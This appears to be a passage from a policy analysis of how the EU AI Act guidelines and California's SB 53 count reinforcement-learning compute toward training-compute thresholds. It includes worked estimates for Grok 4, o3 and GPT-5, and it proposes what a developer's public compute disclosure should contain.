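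On that reading, RL takes about 8 FLOP per parameter for each token. The Commission offers 6 × parameters × tokens as an approximation for some language models, but a developer who used it for RL would leave out the compute used to generate tokens. The true RL figure would then be a third higher than the reported one. The Commission accepts an error of 30 per cent, but that margin applies to total compute, so the omission matters little if RL is a small part of the total.

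Developers don't have to count compute spent on evaluations, exploratory research or failed experiments in generating data. Epoch AI also leaves experiments out of what it calls training compute, so its estimates are roughly comparable with the legal total. Nor do developers have to count the training of a larger model that generates data for a smaller one. If GPT-4.5 generated non-public training data for GPT-5, OpenAI would count the compute used to generate that data but not the compute used to train GPT-4.5. Training a reward model, which scores rollouts, is also exempt. The exemption doesn't mention running the reward model, which probably counts under the general rule.

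An 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. The Commission also treats all of a company's development after the large pretraining run as work on the same model, even after release, so RL compute accumulates across versions.

Developers have to estimate total training compute before pretraining starts. Suppose a company plans 9e24 FLOP of pretraining and 2e24 of RL. Pretraining alone would stay below the threshold, but the planned total of 1.1e25 exceeds it, so the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. If the company decides to add the RL later, the two weeks start when it learns that the model will cross the threshold.

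The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, although they aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

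### How California counts RL

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explicitly counts RL toward its compute threshold. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained, or started to train, a model for which it used or "intends to use" more than 1e26 operations. That total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish a safety framework.

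The California definition is much less detailed than the Commission's guidelines.

| Question | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Do weight updates in RL count? | Yes | Yes |
| Do discarded rollouts count? | Yes, on the natural reading | Not specified |
| Do failed experiments count? | Generally not | Not specified |
| Does the number format matter? | No | No, and integer operations count too |
| How large an error is acceptable? | 30 per cent of the reported estimate | Not specified |

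The omissions matter most for a model near 1e26. A developer that discarded most of its rollouts could get different totals depending on whether it counted the discarded ones.

### Grok 4, o3 and GPT-5

Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 FLOP for Grok 4 is 50 times the EU threshold and five times California's. The other readings of xAI's chart give totals from 3.9e26 to 9.2e26, all above both thresholds, so the answer is the same whichever reading is correct. Even without RL, three months of 16-bit pretraining on 100,000 H100s would exceed California's threshold of 1e26 FLOP at any utilisation above 13 per cent.

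Ord's pretraining figure for o3, about 1e25 FLOP, happens to equal the EU threshold. The table shows the totals from adding the low, middle and high estimates of o3's RL compute to Ord's figure and to two alternative pretraining figures.

| Pretraining | RL of 1e23 | RL of 5e23 | RL of 1e25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8e24 | 8.1e24 | 8.5e24 | 1.8e25 |
| 1e25 | 1.01e25 | 1.05e25 | 2.0e25 |
| 2e25 | 2.01e25 | 2.05e25 | 3.0e25 |

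If Ord's figure for o3's pretraining compute is exact, any amount of RL puts the model over the EU threshold of 1e25. But it is a round number, and a 20 per cent error in it would be larger than all the RL compute in the low and middle cases. An analyst therefore needs better evidence about pretraining to tell whether o3 crossed the threshold. RL would be enough to cross it alone only in the high case, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. None of the totals is close to California's threshold.

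GPT-5's RL share matters much more. Epoch AI estimates that the model's RL compute was 10 to 200 per cent of its pretraining compute. The next table uses a pretraining figure of 4e25 FLOP. Adding 25 per cent for RL gives 5e25 FLOP, Epoch AI's median estimate of the total.

| RL as a share of pretraining | RL compute | Total training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4e24 | 4.4e25 |
| 100% | 4e25 | 8e25 |
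| 200% | 8e25 | 1.2e26 |

GPT-5 is above the EU threshold in every row but crosses California's only in the last, which is the least likely because Epoch AI thinks the total was probably under 1e26 FLOP. The result also depends on the pretraining figure. The total passes 1e26 FLOP if pretraining exceeds 3.3e25 FLOP at an RL share of 200 per cent, or 9.1e25 FLOP at 10 per cent.

The answer could also depend on the unit. If OpenAI announced that GPT-5's RL had taken twice as many GPU-hours as its pretraining, and RL ran at a fifth of pretraining's speed, RL would have used 40 per cent as many FLOP as pretraining. The total would be 5.6e25 FLOP, rather than the 1.2e26 it would be if RL had used twice as many FLOP.

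The release dates affect when the EU duties apply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the EU market before 2 August 2025. That would cover o3 and Grok 4, but not GPT-5, which came out five days after the cutoff.

### When an imprecise statement is enough

An analyst should work out the lowest and highest compute totals consistent with the developer's statement. If both are on the same side of the threshold, the statement is precise enough, even if it leaves the total uncertain by a factor of two or more. If they are on different sides, the analyst can't tell from the statement alone whether the model crosses the threshold.

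Epoch AI's estimates for two Anthropic models show why the range matters more than the central figure. Epoch AI puts Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP, a wide range that is entirely above the EU threshold. Its central estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5e26 FLOP, which is above California's threshold. But Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative and thinks the true figure is probably between 5e25 and 2e26, so the model could be on either side of the threshold.

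Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Cursor has said that it used more compute for Composer 1.5's post-training than for pretraining the base model. If Cursor was measuring compute in FLOP, post-training would easily exceed the threshold. If it was counting GPU-hours, post-training might not, because RL can perform less than a third as many operations per GPU-hour as pretraining. So if Cursor took its base model from another company, its statement isn't enough to determine whether these duties apply.

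The thresholds may change. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex. However, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. If the Commission raised the threshold to 1e26, GPT-5's status would become as uncertain in the EU as it is in California.

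### What authorities receive and what the public sees

A company notifying the Commission that a model will cross 1e25 FLOP must give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate. Separately, the AI Act's *Annex XI* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) requires developers to document the computational resources and time used for training.

The EU's voluntary code of practice includes the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which covers training compute. Developers must report the amount to the EU's AI Office to at least two significant figures, but only when the office requests it. National authorities can obtain the order of magnitude through the AI Office. Companies that build products on the model don't receive a compute figure.

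The form also has a field for training time in "hardware days", which lets the AI Office check the compute figure. Suppose a developer reports 6e25 FLOP and 2 million H100-days. At a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second per GPU, that implies 35 per cent utilisation. Since the developer may round the days to one significant figure, the true value could be from 28 to 46 per cent, which is still plausible for a run that is mostly pretraining. Utilisation above 100 per cent would indicate a mistake or a faster number format, which the form has no field for.

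The form has only one entry for training compute, so even the AI Office may not learn how much of it was RL. Developers describe the training stages and how they measured compute in words, but the form doesn't specifically require a figure for each stage. The Act, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, lets the Commission set common measurement methods, which could make the figures easier to compare.

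Checking a declared total is harder than collecting it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss comparing different measurement methods, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. Monitoring clusters could also help find runs that a developer hasn't declared.

Very little of the compute documentation that developers give authorities becomes public. The AI Act requires authorities to keep it confidential, and the summary that developers must publish covers training data, not compute. Article 52, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. Being on that list wouldn't prove that a model crossed 1e25 FLOP, because the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute.

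California's public transparency report covers matters such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and larger companies also summarize their risk assessments. It has no entry for compute. The confidential reports that companies send to the state's Office of Emergency Services concern safety incidents and catastrophic risks from internal use, so they don't routinely contain a compute figure either.

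Without public compute figures, even basic claims about the law can be wrong. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* states that no current model meets the 1e26 threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above the current generation. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 passed it in February 2025 and that about 30 notable models will have passed it by the start of 2027 if the trend continues.

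### What a sufficient public statement would contain

A developer could make outside estimates unnecessary by publishing the following:

- The amount of compute and its unit, with separate figures for pretraining and RL. A ratio to an earlier model is enough only if the developer has published that model's figure.
- The stages included, such as supervised fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. For RL, the developer should say whether the figure covers rollouts, scoring and weight updates.
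- The number format and average utilisation in each stage, along with the type of chip.
- The base model, and whether the total includes its pretraining. Otherwise readers may count the pretraining twice or leave it out.
- The treatment of discarded rollouts, abandoned runs and experiments. A discarded rollout is part of a run that went into the released model, while an abandoned run may have contributed nothing to it.
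- The error range, and whether the figure comes from measurements during training or from a later estimate.

Such a statement could be short. For example, a hypothetical developer might report using 4.0e25 FLOP to pretrain a new base model and 2.2e25 for RL, including discarded rollouts and scoring but not experiments or abandoned runs. It would also state the chip type, number formats, utilisation and a margin of error of 10 per cent. The total would be between 5.6e25 and 6.8e25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold and below California's.
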